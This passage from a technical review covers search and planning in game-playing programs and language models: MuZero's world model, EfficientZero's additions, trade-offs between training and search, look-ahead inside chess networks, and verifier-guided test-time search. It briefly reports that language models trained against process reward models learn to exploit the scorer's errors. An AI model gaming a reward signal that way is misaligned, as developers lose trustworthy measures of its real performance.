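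A second test replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action without consulting the policy. Performance collapsed, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, using five simulations to try each action once and then picking the one with the highest value was far worse than following the policy without search. The value function had learned from situations the policy leads to, so its estimates for unlikely actions were often wrong. This result counts against Jang's suggestion that a program could do without a policy by ranking every successor position by value. That approach might still work with a value function that had learned from a wider range of positions.

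Planning also did little to help MuZero cope with new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained programs to play Minipacman on 5, 10 or 100 mazes, then tested them on unfamiliar ones. Planning with the learned world model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but more simulations lowered scores. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially for programs that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off well below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved.

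### What MuZero's world model learns

He, Moerland and colleagues (*What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, 2024) tested whether MuZero's world model is value equivalent, meaning that it predicts the same rewards and values as the real game. They trained 80 programs on the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, a deterministic version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and Atari Breakout. They then compared the total reward the world model predicted for many sequences of actions with the reward the real game gave.

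Predictions one or two steps ahead were accurate. Errors grew with each further step, even for the policy that had collected the training data. They also grew as a sequence became less likely under that policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, world models saved early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same program learned later. This limits how much planning can improve a policy, because a deeper search will not find a better way of playing if the world model predicts low rewards for it.

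He and colleagues then removed the policy from the search, giving every action the same prior probability. To isolate the world model, they also removed the value network and estimated the value of each position by playing random actions inside the world model. This search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. Putting the policy back helped a lot. With enough simulations, the search then beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by far less than it did with the true rules. In Breakout, it never beat the policy alone.

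The policy in MuZero therefore saves computation and also keeps the search among actions like those in the training data, where the world model is most reliable. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's success may owe less to planning than to the network's structure, since unrolling a world model gives the program a richer way to represent values and policies. Their experiments do not test that idea directly, and removing the value network made the search much weaker than MuZero's usual search.

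Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, studied why MuZero plays well despite these errors. They trained it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, along with a decoder, a network that turns internal states back into pictures of the game. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for several steps and blurred by about the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball disappeared first.

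Guei and colleagues found that averaging value estimates in the tree offsets much of the error in Go, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. In Pong the errors ran in one direction, so averaging didn't help, but they stayed too small to matter. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance began to fall after some thousands of simulations. This matches the theory's prediction that search loses its value where errors no longer cancel.

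### EfficientZero and two hours of play

EfficientZero is the best-known attempt to repair MuZero's world model for cases where experience is scarce. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, tested it on Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which a program may take only 100,000 actions per game. Each action lasts four frames, so this is about two hours of play. The score for each game is

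(program − random play) / (human − random play)

where the human also had about two hours of practice. In Pong, for example, random play scores −20.7, the human 14.6 and EfficientZero 20.6, which gives 1.17. EfficientZero's median over the 26 games was 1.16. The best earlier program had reached 0.415, and MuZero, in Ye and colleagues' own implementation, 0.227. DQN, the 2015 program that first learned Atari games from the screen with a deep network, has a median of 0.96 on the same games, using 500 times as much play.

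The comparison with people has limits. The essay *EfficientZero* points out that a person comes to an Atari game with years of experience of the world, which makes the program's result more impressive. But the benchmark leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore for a long time before finding any reward.

In the essay's summary, EfficientZero is MuZero plus SPR. SPR (Self-Predictive Representations), the previous leader on this test, had no tree search and learned the value of each action directly, but it also trained its network to predict the network's own future internal states.

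EfficientZero took *reanalysis* from MuZero. Stored games are a flawed source of training targets because the search that chose their moves relied on an older, weaker network. Reanalysis runs a new search on a stored position with the latest network and uses the result as a new training target. The observations and rewards stay the same, but the recommended moves improve. EfficientZero did this for 99 percent of its policy targets and all of its value targets. Its settings imply that it drew each stored position about 300 times on average, so it used a lot of computation to learn more from a little experience.

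### The three additions

The first addition is the *consistency loss*. MuZero's world model learns only from rewards, values and policies. These are a few numbers at each step, and early in training most of them are zero or unreliable. EfficientZero also trains the world model to predict the internal state that the network computes from the next real screen, for five steps in a row. Each state contains at least several hundred numbers, so the world model learns from every observed step, even when the player scores nothing.

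The *value prefix* addresses uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. If the ball in Pong is heading past a motionless paddle, the player will clearly lose a point, but it is hard to predict on which frame. MuZero predicts the reward for each step separately and adds the predictions together. EfficientZero directly predicts the running total, which is all the search needs. If the point might be lost at the third, fourth or fifth step, a prediction for any one of those steps is unreliable, but the total after five steps is certainly −1.

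*Off-policy correction* adjusts value targets computed from old games. MuZero estimates a position's value from the next few real rewards plus the predicted value of the position after them. In an old game, those rewards come from decisions the program would no longer make. EfficientZero uses five real rewards for fresh games and one fewer for every 30,000 training steps of age, down to a minimum of one. It then runs a new search from the position where the real rewards end and uses the value from that search.

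| Version | Median | Mean | Games above human level, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.160 | 1.904 | 14 |
| Without consistency loss | 0.340 | 0.881 | 4 |
| Without value prefix | 0.552 | 1.482 | 10 |
| Without off-policy correction | 0.836 | 1.475 | 12 |
| MuZero (none of the three) | 0.227 | 0.562 | 5 |

Removing each of the three additions separately lowers the median score by 0.820, 0.608 and 0.324. These drops sum to 1.752, almost twice the 0.933 by which EfficientZero beats MuZero, so each addition works better when the others are present. Ye and colleagues tested five of the eight possible combinations, leaving out the three with a single addition, so the table doesn't show how much the consistency loss would have helped by itself.

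The ranking of the other two additions depends on the measure. By the median, the value prefix matters much more than off-policy correction, but by the mean they are equal. The median is fragile because it falls halfway between Q*bert at 1.15 and Pong at 1.17, and the next game down, Freeway, is at 0.74. If two of the fourteen games above human level dropped far enough, the median would fall to 0.60. The mean is sensitive to Breakout, which at 14 times the human score supplies more than a quarter of it. The consistency loss matters most on every measure, by a margin too large for either weakness to explain. In Ye and colleagues' supplement, an average over three training runs gives the full program a median of 1.09, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

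### Why the additions work

Ye and colleagues have good evidence for part of their account of the consistency loss. They froze trained networks and tried to reconstruct the screen from the internal states. States computed from real screens gave good pictures with or without the consistency loss, but states predicted by the world model gave recognisable pictures only with it. MuZero's predicted states had apparently drifted away from those computed from real screens. Ye and colleagues also ruled out the simpler explanation that the benefit came from slightly shifting and brightening the images during training, which can help a network by itself. Leaving this out changed the scores far less than removing the consistency loss.

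The essay's author was nevertheless "still puzzling over why this technique works so well". The network is random at the start of training, so the consistency loss trains the world model to predict arbitrary features of the next screen, which need not matter for winning. The loss could just as easily have wasted the network's capacity on irrelevant details, and the author saw no way to have known beforehand whether the benefit or the waste would be larger. The result is more puzzling under the theory of value equivalence, in which a model's freedom to ignore irrelevant details is an advantage. A plausible explanation is that with two hours of data the program lacks training signal, not capacity. Ye and colleagues cut the world model from 16 main building blocks to one and found that the smaller network had enough capacity.

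If that explanation is right, the additions should matter less with more data, as the bias-variance argument also predicts. Ye and colleagues report roughly this pattern. With more data, the consistency loss still speeds up training, the value prefix helps mainly at the start, and off-policy correction becomes unnecessary. Guei and colleagues, who did not limit their programs to two hours of play, compared versions with and without the consistency loss in Go and Breakout and found no clear trend in playing strength. But all of their versions also learned to reconstruct the screen or board. Reconstruction gives the world model a rich training signal, which may have made the consistency loss redundant.

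The explanation fits the value prefix less well. In a test on stored Pong games, predicting each reward separately gave a lower error on the training data but a much higher one on new data, which supports the idea that predicting exact timing invites overfitting. Ye and colleagues therefore expect the value prefix to matter most in games with rare rewards, such as Pong, and less in games with frequent ones, such as Q*bert. In their results, however, removing it does more damage in Q*bert, where the score falls from 13,782 to 6,360, than in Pong, where it falls from 20.1 to 16.8.

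Off-policy correction has the clearest explanation. It uses a shorter run of real rewards for old games and a new search, and most of its benefit comes from the shorter run, which is the simpler part. Ye and colleagues removed each part separately in eight games. On Q*bert, the score fell from 15,269 to 7,945 without the shorter run and to 14,738 without the new search. Removing the new search made little difference in most of the eight games.

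None of these experiments removed search from EfficientZero, so they don't measure how much search contributed to its score. SPR, which had a similar consistency loss but no search, scored 0.415. EfficientZero without the consistency loss, but with search and the other two additions, scored 0.340. The full EfficientZero, which had both search and the consistency loss, scored 1.160. These scores suggest that search and a well-trained world model interact strongly, although SPR also differed from EfficientZero in other ways.

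Later programs scored higher than EfficientZero on Atari 100k. EfficientZero V2 (2024) extended the method to tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, and adopted a form of the Gumbel search described above. BBF (2023) also reached superhuman aggregate scores, with a larger network and no tree search.

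## How much search a larger network can replace

BBF's Atari scores suggest that a larger network can sometimes replace search. Most ablations can't test this because they remove search without changing the network's size. Researchers have to vary both to measure how much search a larger network can replace.

### Trading search for training in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports the cleanest experiment of this kind. It uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect one pair of opposite sides. Enlarging the board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones trained AlphaZero programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks of different widths and depths. Every program searched 64 positions per move during training, and Jones rated them in Elo relative to perfect play.

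For each board, Jones plotted the best rating that any program reached with a given amount of training compute. Every curve is flat at the level of random play, then rises in a straight line (with compute on a logarithmic scale), then flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so going from 5×5 to 9×9 multiplies it by about 7⁴, or 2,400.

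Because the curves shift so regularly, results on small boards predict results on larger ones. Jones fitted his curves to the smaller boards alone and compared the forecasts with his measurements on the larger boards. The error fell roughly exponentially as he included more small boards. This suggests that small experiments on easy problems could help forecast how much compute a hard problem needs, although here the hard problem was the same game on a larger board.

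Jones then varied the amount of search after training, on the 9×9 board only. At equal playing strength, ten times more training compute made up for about 15 times less search compute per move. This trade-off held until the search covered only a single position, leaving the choice of move to the network's output alone. Jones suggests that search during play helps so much because it has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise.

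The best way to divide computation between training and play depends on how often the program will play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which refits Jones's measurements, reports that one of his small networks uses about 4.12 million operations for each position it searches, so a 64-position search takes about 264 million. Suppose a program with that search needed 10¹⁵ operations of training. By Jones's exchange rate between training and search, the three programs below would be equally strong. The totals are in units of 10¹⁵ operations and cover both training and play.

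| Training compute | Search compute per move | Total after 10,000 moves | Total after 1 million moves | Total after 100 million moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.96 billion operations | 0.14 | 4.1 | 396 |
| 1 | 264 million operations | 1.0 | 1.3 | 27 |
| 10 | 18 million operations | 10 | 10 | 12 |

A program that will play millions of games should train for longer and search less per move than one that will play a few hundred. If the developer can choose any amount of training, total compute is lowest when training uses about 1.18 times as much compute as all later moves combined (1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15). Training then takes about 54 percent of the total, however many moves the program will play. With a hundred times more moves to play, the best amount of training compute rises about eightfold and the best amount of search per move falls about twelvefold.

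This reasoning fails when too little compute remains to run the network once per move. Another tenfold increase in training would leave 1.2 million operations per move, fewer than even the small network needs for one evaluation. Larger networks reach this limit sooner because each evaluation takes more operations.

Even a program at the floor depends heavily on search done during training. All of Jones's training runs used 64-position searches to choose moves and to set the network's targets, so most of his extra training compute went to search. The trade-off he measured shows when searching before deployment takes less compute than searching after it, but not whether a program could learn as well without search.

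### AlphaZero's power laws

Neumann and Gros (2022) studied two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. The networks had layers between 4 and 256 units wide. Neumann and Gros trained each version six times, always with 300 simulations per move.

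They measure strength by a number γ, defined so that player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ, so a straight line in Elo against the logarithm of compute means that γ follows a power law. For Connect Four they found

γ ∝ N^0.88 and γ ∝ C^0.55

where N is the number of parameters, for programs with ample training, and C is training compute, for programs of the best size. The exponents for Pentago are almost identical. Ten times the parameters adds about 350 Elo, which corresponds to an expected score of 88 percent against the smaller program. Ten times the compute adds 220 Elo, or 78 percent. Jones's curves for Hex imply a compute exponent of about 1.3, more than twice as large. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but mention that Jones increased depth along with width, while they changed only the width.

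The two exponents together imply that the best network size grows as C^0.62, so with ten times the compute, the best network is about four times larger. By that standard, the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero networks were too small for their training compute, possibly by a factor of up to 100. This estimate is a long extrapolation, from Connect Four to Go and from simple fully connected layers to residual ones. A smaller network also leaves time for more search at each move, which matters when a program has limited time to play.

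In an appendix, Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four programs the same compute per move, so programs with larger networks got fewer simulations. The smallest networks had up to a hundred times as many simulations as the largest. Strength rose with network size at first, despite the reduced search, but the largest networks fell short of the trend. With more compute per move, the rise continued to larger sizes. For a fixed thinking time, the best program in this game combines a fairly large network with some search, and a longer thinking time justifies both a larger network and more simulations. The comparison leaves out the compute used for training, and including it would favour the smaller networks.

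### Why larger networks help, and when they don't

A later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), traces these power laws to how often each position occurs. Every game of Connect Four starts from the same empty board. If the seven possible moves were equally likely at each turn, each of the seven next positions would occur in a seventh of games, and each of the 49 after that in a forty-ninth. The position ranked r-th by frequency would therefore occur in very roughly 1/r of games. This pattern is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in text. According to one theory of language-model scaling, networks learn separate pieces of knowledge in order of frequency, and larger networks learn more of the rare ones.

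AlphaZero's games fit much of this account. The positions it meets follow Zipf's law, and its value estimates are most accurate for the most frequent positions. Those are mostly openings, which take a conventional solver longest to evaluate, so the network's accuracy follows how common a position is rather than how easy it is to solve. When Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the programs chose their moves, the frequency curve and the benefit from network size changed together. The games fit less well with the formula from the theory for language models, in which the scaling exponent is the Zipf exponent minus one. The Zipf exponents in these games range from about 0.8 to 1.0, so the formula would predict no benefit from size. The formula also concerns prediction error rather than playing strength, and Neumann and Gros accept that a full theory is still missing.

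In checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds, programs became stronger as network size increased up to a point, then weaker as it increased further. Players in both games capture pieces until few or none are left, so many games reach the same late positions. In Oware, the larger networks were better than the smaller ones at estimating the value of late positions but worse at estimating the value of openings. The largest network's error on openings fell early in training and later rose again.

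This trade-off hurts a program that searches. Few moves are possible near the end of a game, so search can find the best one without the network, but an opening is far too complex to search through. Neumann and Gros suspect that the values of openings are easier to forget because they keep changing as the program improves, while the values of endings stay fixed. This explanation is tentative, since removing all late positions from training did not solve the problem. Different training settings also produced stronger Oware programs, and other researchers have found ways to train larger reinforcement-learning networks.

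### Width against simulations in one experiment

*AlphaCNOT* (Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues, 2026) applied the AlphaZero method to building a given quantum circuit from as few CNOT gates as possible. A CNOT gate is an operation on two qubits, the units of a quantum computer. Engineers want to minimize these gates because they are especially prone to error. For five-qubit circuits, the researchers trained sixteen versions of their program, one for each combination of four network widths and four numbers of simulations. The table gives the average number of gates (lower is better) with the better of their two reward schemes.

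| Units per layer | 1 simulation | 10 simulations | 50 simulations | 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10.40 | 8.55 | 8.40 | 8.25 |
| 128 | 9.96 | 8.30 | 8.21 | 8.10 |
| 256 | 9.59 | 8.17 | 8.11 | 8.05 |
| 512 | 9.61 | 8.11 | 8.08 | 8.02 |

Every version limited to one simulation, which effectively switches search off, did worse than every version that searched. The narrowest network with ten simulations beat the widest with one by more than one gate. Increasing the width from 64 to 512 saved 0.79 gates without search, 0.44 with ten simulations and 0.23 with a hundred. Search and size therefore each add less here when the program already has plenty of the other.

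Cossio and colleagues conclude that the widest layers bring limited benefits for the computation they require, but the training times suggest that extra width is worthwhile once there is some search. The 512-unit network with ten simulations averaged 8.11 gates after 28 minutes of training, while the 64-unit network with a hundred simulations averaged 8.25 after 6 hours 41 minutes. The first few simulations help far more than extra width, but beyond ten, widening the network improves results with less training time than adding simulations.

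The comparison is less fair to the networks without search, which trained for only 6 to 10 minutes. A network with one simulation might have improved with ten times as much training. The number of simulations changed in both training and use, so the table can't separate the effect of better training targets from that of better final choices. The problem is also small, with five qubits and only 20 possible gates at each step.

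### Chess without search

The strongest evidence that a network can replace search comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that relies on search. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each estimate. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single Stockfish process about 24 years. The largest network has 270 million parameters. It estimates the value of each legal move and plays the move with the highest value, without building a search tree.

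In fast games against people on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, but against other programs it reached only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People often resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups of players may have ratings that aren't comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

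The network also used some search, in completely won positions. Many moves in such a position have an estimated winning chance near 100 percent, so the network could switch between plans and fail to win. When the network and Stockfish both rated the network's top five moves above 99 percent, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them.

The paper also includes a tournament between programs, which gives a better idea of what search adds. The table uses the versions of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (an open-source successor to AlphaZero) that choose moves with the value network. Those versions rate each position they could move to, so even "without search" they look one move ahead.

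| Program | Elo without search | Elo with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer | 2,299 | – |

Leela's network without search comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network can replace nearly all the benefit an older program got from search. But the same search still adds 440 points to Leela, almost as much as the 478 it adds to AlphaZero.

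Stockfish, with the time limit it had when labelling the data, was rated 2,711 in the tournament. The transformer was 412 points lower, which implies an expected score of about 9 percent against Stockfish. Increasing the network from 9 million to 270 million parameters had added 274 points. At that rate, closing the gap would take a network about 170 times larger, but the last doubling in size added only 40 points, which is below that rate. Ruoss and colleagues doubt that size alone will be enough and suggest that a different architecture may be necessary.

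Architecture makes a difference. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) presents a transformer designed specifically for chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, it outperforms their own networks of comparable size while using less computation. It also identifies some fortresses that the best search-based engines misjudge. In a fortress, the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, but searching through a long sequence of moves may never reveal that no progress is possible.

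How well a network learns from search also depends on what it is trained to predict. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained one network on the value of every legal move and another only on Stockfish's best move. The first solved 83.3 percent of a set of chess puzzles and the second 65.7 percent. Most of the difference came from the first network having more labels, since a position with thirty legal moves gives thirty values but only one best move. Search is a productive source of training data partly because it can evaluate moves that no strong player would choose.

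### Can training absorb everything search does?

Gwern has argued that Jones's results confirm that a network without search can efficiently absorb anything tree search does if it trains for longer. This claim holds up well when the aim is to match a fixed level of play. Jones's networks did this on 9×9 Hex, and Leela's came close to matching AlphaZero's level in chess.

It is weaker as a claim that search becomes unnecessary. Once a network has caught up with an older program's search, its developers can add search again and move ahead, as the 440 points for Leela show. In Go, AlphaGo Zero was 2,130 Elo weaker without search. Nobody has measured how much training would close that gap. At the rate for Hex, it would take about 12,000 times as much training compute, and at the rate for Connect Four about 5 billion times. These figures are extrapolated from small games and from programs that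 used search as they played, so they are illustrations more than estimates. But they show how much the claim depends on the exchange rate between training and search, which varies greatly between games.

It is also doubtful that distillation can replace search efficiently when a program will face few positions, or unusual ones. Search uses computation on the position at hand, while distillation has to cover every position that might come up. In the example above, the program with the most training required the least total computation only after tens of millions of moves.

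Distillation also needs a supply of better moves to learn from. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained on labels is unlikely to outperform the source of those labels by much. AlphaZero avoids this limit because its search keeps producing better targets as the network improves. Without search, a network needs another source of improvement, such as reward from the game itself. The same question applies to language models, though the tradeoff between training and inference compute is different for them.

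### Looking for planning inside networks

A network might replace search by learning to recognise patterns in which a certain move tends to be good, or by learning to work out future moves internally as it processes a position. Learned patterns may fail in unfamiliar positions where calculation would still work.

Researchers can test whether a network contains a particular fact, such as the best move two turns later, with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict that fact from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the internal values and see whether the output changes.

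Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network without search. They made an altered copy of each of a set of chess puzzles, then ran the network on the original while replacing its internal values for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered copy. For most squares this made little difference. But it greatly reduced the odds the network gave the correct first move when the square was where the player would move on the third move, after the opponent's reply. The network was therefore using information about a later move to choose the first.

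The result does not establish that the network searches. The squares for the second move, the opponent's reply, were not similarly important, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. They also chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the network may rely on simpler patterns in other positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh appears to be close to the limit, since a probe can read it only poorly, though still better than it can from an untrained network. The paper also reports evidence that the network considers several possible continuations, more like a tree than a single line. The results depend heavily on the type of puzzle, so the network probably doesn't apply one general procedure to every position.

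The network may find a move by looking ahead and still not choose it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network "forgets", where an intermediate layer favours the solution but the final output does not. It repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles to check whether the look-ahead had failed, and concludes that learned preferences for certain kinds of move had overridden the look-ahead. In a tree search, by contrast, a strong preference against a move loses influence as the number of simulations grows.

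All these chess networks learned from moves that search had chosen, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studied a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward alone. The network had no tree search or separate world model, though its design let it process the same position several times before acting. Bush and colleagues used probes to read from its activations which squares the player would later step on and where the boxes would go. By writing a different plan into those activations, they could make the network take the longer of two routes, which showed that the plans influenced its actions. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra processing before a move.

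The Sokoban result is the best evidence here that a network can learn to plan without training on the results of search. But Sokoban is a small puzzle with fixed rules, and the network's repeated processing suits planning, so the result offers little evidence of how much scale a harder task would need.

Internal planning can also miss what a very short search would find. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the computation in a recent Leela network into thousands of simpler features that they could strengthen or suppress individually. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gives that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. By suppressing features, Lin and colleagues traced the network's indecision to an overestimate of defensive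 needs connected with the pawn on g2, which biased it towards a more cautious move. A search using the PUCT rule and settings from the earlier two-move example would try the queen move within about 16 simulations and then detect the checkmate by applying the rules of chess.

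## Tree search and value models in language-model experiments

Searching for answers helps language models, but the evidence for tree search in particular is much weaker than it is in games. A chess program can list the legal moves in a position and recognise checkmate, whereas a language model working on a mathematics problem has a vast number of possible next sentences and usually no rule for telling whether a half-finished solution is on the right track.

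### Four ways to spend inference compute

The simplest method is one long chain of reasoning, in which the network writes out its working, checks it, changes its approach if necessary, and then gives an answer. With majority voting, the network answers a question many times and the program takes the most common answer. With *best-of-N*, a verifier picks one of N answers. Tree search uses a verifier earlier, on unfinished solutions. The network proposes several next steps, and the program continues only from the promising ones. In *beam search*, the simplest version, the program keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, called the beam width, at each step.

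The verifier in a tree search is usually a *process reward model* (PRM), a network that scores each step of a solution. A PRM that learns to predict whether the solution will end in a correct answer is a value function.

Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, while verifying fails when the verifier accepts wrong answers. Suppose a network answers a question correctly in 10 percent of samples. Sixteen samples will include a correct answer 81 percent of the time, but if 30 percent of samples make the same mistake, the vote will usually pick the mistake, and more samples make that more likely. A verifier can find the rare correct answer, but if it accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, a third of the answers it accepts will be wrong, however many samples the network produces. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes from a talk by the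 researcher Noam Brown, reports that voting stopped helping Google's Minerva model on mathematics problems before it reached 100 samples.

One long chain of reasoning can do far better than a vote among short answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain. On AIME 2024, a 30-question contest for strong high-school students, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. R1 scored 79.8 percent with one chain per question. On a larger set of 2024 contest problems, sixteen GPT-4o answers totaled about 11,400 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 8,800 for R1's average chain. Voting still barely improved GPT-4o's score of 24.7 percent, while R1 scored 61.8 percent.

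The test is unequal even with the same number of tokens, because the two networks differ in size and R1 had extra training on exactly this kind of problem. R1 clearly uses its tokens better, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of a long chain from that of the extra training.

R1 also gains from repeated sampling. Voting raised its AIME score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent, and at least one of 64 chains was correct on 90.0 percent of the questions. The test has 30 questions, so voting answered 26 correctly, and a perfect verifier choosing among the 64 chains would have answered 27.

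### Comparisons at equal compute

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early comparison of ways to use test-time compute. They tested a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 tries, then chose the best method for each level. Revising one answer several times tended to work better on easier problems, while harder problems more often called for independent attempts or tree search with a PRM. When they chose between revisions and independent attempts in this way, they beat best-of-N with a quarter of the compute. With tree search, they came close to this result at some compute budgets.

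Those savings exclude the compute needed to judge how difficult each question is. With a budget of 64 answers per question, 2,048 preliminary tries would take 32 times as much compute as the answers themselves.

Snell and colleagues first trained their verifier, a PRM, on a public set of human labels for steps written by GPT-4, but found that even best-of-N could exploit its errors. So they had PaLM 2 complete each partial solution many times and used the share of successes as the label. The resulting PRM estimates how likely PaLM 2 is to succeed from a partial solution, much as AlphaZero's value network estimates the expected result from a Go position.

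They then asked whether a small network with extra inference compute could match one with 14 times as many parameters. The answer depends on how much people use the network. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and writing takes about two. If both networks train on X tokens and the larger one writes Y tokens in total, equal compute lets the smaller one write

14 + 39 · X/Y

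times as much text. With ten times more training text than written text, it can write about 404 times as much. With the ratio reversed, it can write only 18 times as much.

When the networks generated little text relative to the amount used in training, the smaller network with extra inference compute often did better than the larger one. As the amount of generated text grew, it kept that advantage only on easier questions. On the hardest questions, extra inference compute hardly helped, and a larger network was the better use of compute. In Jones's Hex experiments, training compute could replace search at a steady rate until little search remained. Here, extra search cannot make up for a smaller network that almost never produces a good step for the verifier to choose. The larger network also gave only one answer per question, so the experiment doesn't show how much search would have improved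 it.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extends this approach to a common case where the PRM was trained on a different network's solutions. It argues that the best method depends on the verifier as well as on the network and the question. In best-of-N, the verifier affects only the final choice, but in tree search it also determines which solutions the network finishes.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, studied when a wider beam stops helping. They assume that one of n candidate steps is correct, that its true quality exceeds the others' by Δ, and that each score includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of σ. With more wrong candidates, it becomes likelier that one of them gets a luckily high score. Dalal and colleagues estimate that search helps up to about

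n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

candidates. If Δ is equal to σ, the limit is between two and three candidates. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, it is 16, and at 3 times σ it is 91, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

One experiment compared two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. The first was a process reward model (PRM) trained on mathematics. The second was perplexity, which measures how predictable the network's text is under its own probabilities and needs no extra training. With a beam width of four, the network writes sixteen candidates for each step, and the program keeps the four that score best.

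| Network | Accuracy with one sample per step | Accuracy with a beam of 4 and a PRM | Change with a beam of 4 and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | about 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | −5.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | −3.9 points |

Verifier quality clearly matters, but the formula does not explain why accuracy would fall below that of a single sample. If scoring errors were independent and correct steps scored higher on average, picking the top score would still beat picking at random, however many candidates there were. Llama's drop in accuracy is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. If it is real, perplexity scores must have systematically favoured wrong steps, perhaps because bland or repetitive text is easy to predict. Wider search would then reduce accuracy further, for the same reason that it does in games when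 a value network consistently misjudges a type of position.

The beams also used different amounts of compute, since a width of four generates up to sixteen times as much text as a width of one. Qwen gained 3.4 points from the wider beam, but this doesn't show that beam search is a better use of the compute than generating sixteen complete answers and voting among them.

### DeepSeek's failed attempts

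Guo and colleagues tried process reward models (PRMs), which score individual reasoning steps, and tree search while developing R1, but abandoned them. They give three reasons for dropping PRMs. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a network trained against a PRM learns to exploit its errors, so developers have to keep retraining the PRM. They accept that a PRM can help rank finished answers or guide a search, but found that its benefit in large-scale training didn't justify the extra computation.

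Guo and colleagues copied the AlphaZero loop for tree search, starting with a pretrained value function and a network prompted to mark off its reasoning steps. The space of possible continuations was so large that they capped how far the search could extend each position, but the search then got stuck on solutions that were only locally good. The value function guided every step, so its errors led directly to worse text, and the researchers could not improve the function enough to keep the loop going. They conclude that Monte Carlo tree search with a pretrained value function can improve answers at inference time, but that repeated self-improvement through search "remains a significant challenge".

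This account is useful because Guo and colleagues had the resources to try the methods, but it is weak experimental evidence. It gives no scores or compute budgets, so readers can't tell how close the attempts came to working, and the team says its failures don't prove the methods unworkable.

### Why PUCT fits text poorly

PUCT depends on trying the same moves repeatedly, but as Jang noted in the Dwarkesh Podcast discussion, a language model rarely writes the same continuation twice. For example, if a reasoning step is 50 tokens long and the model gives each token in it a probability of 0.8, the whole step has a probability of about 1 in 70,000.

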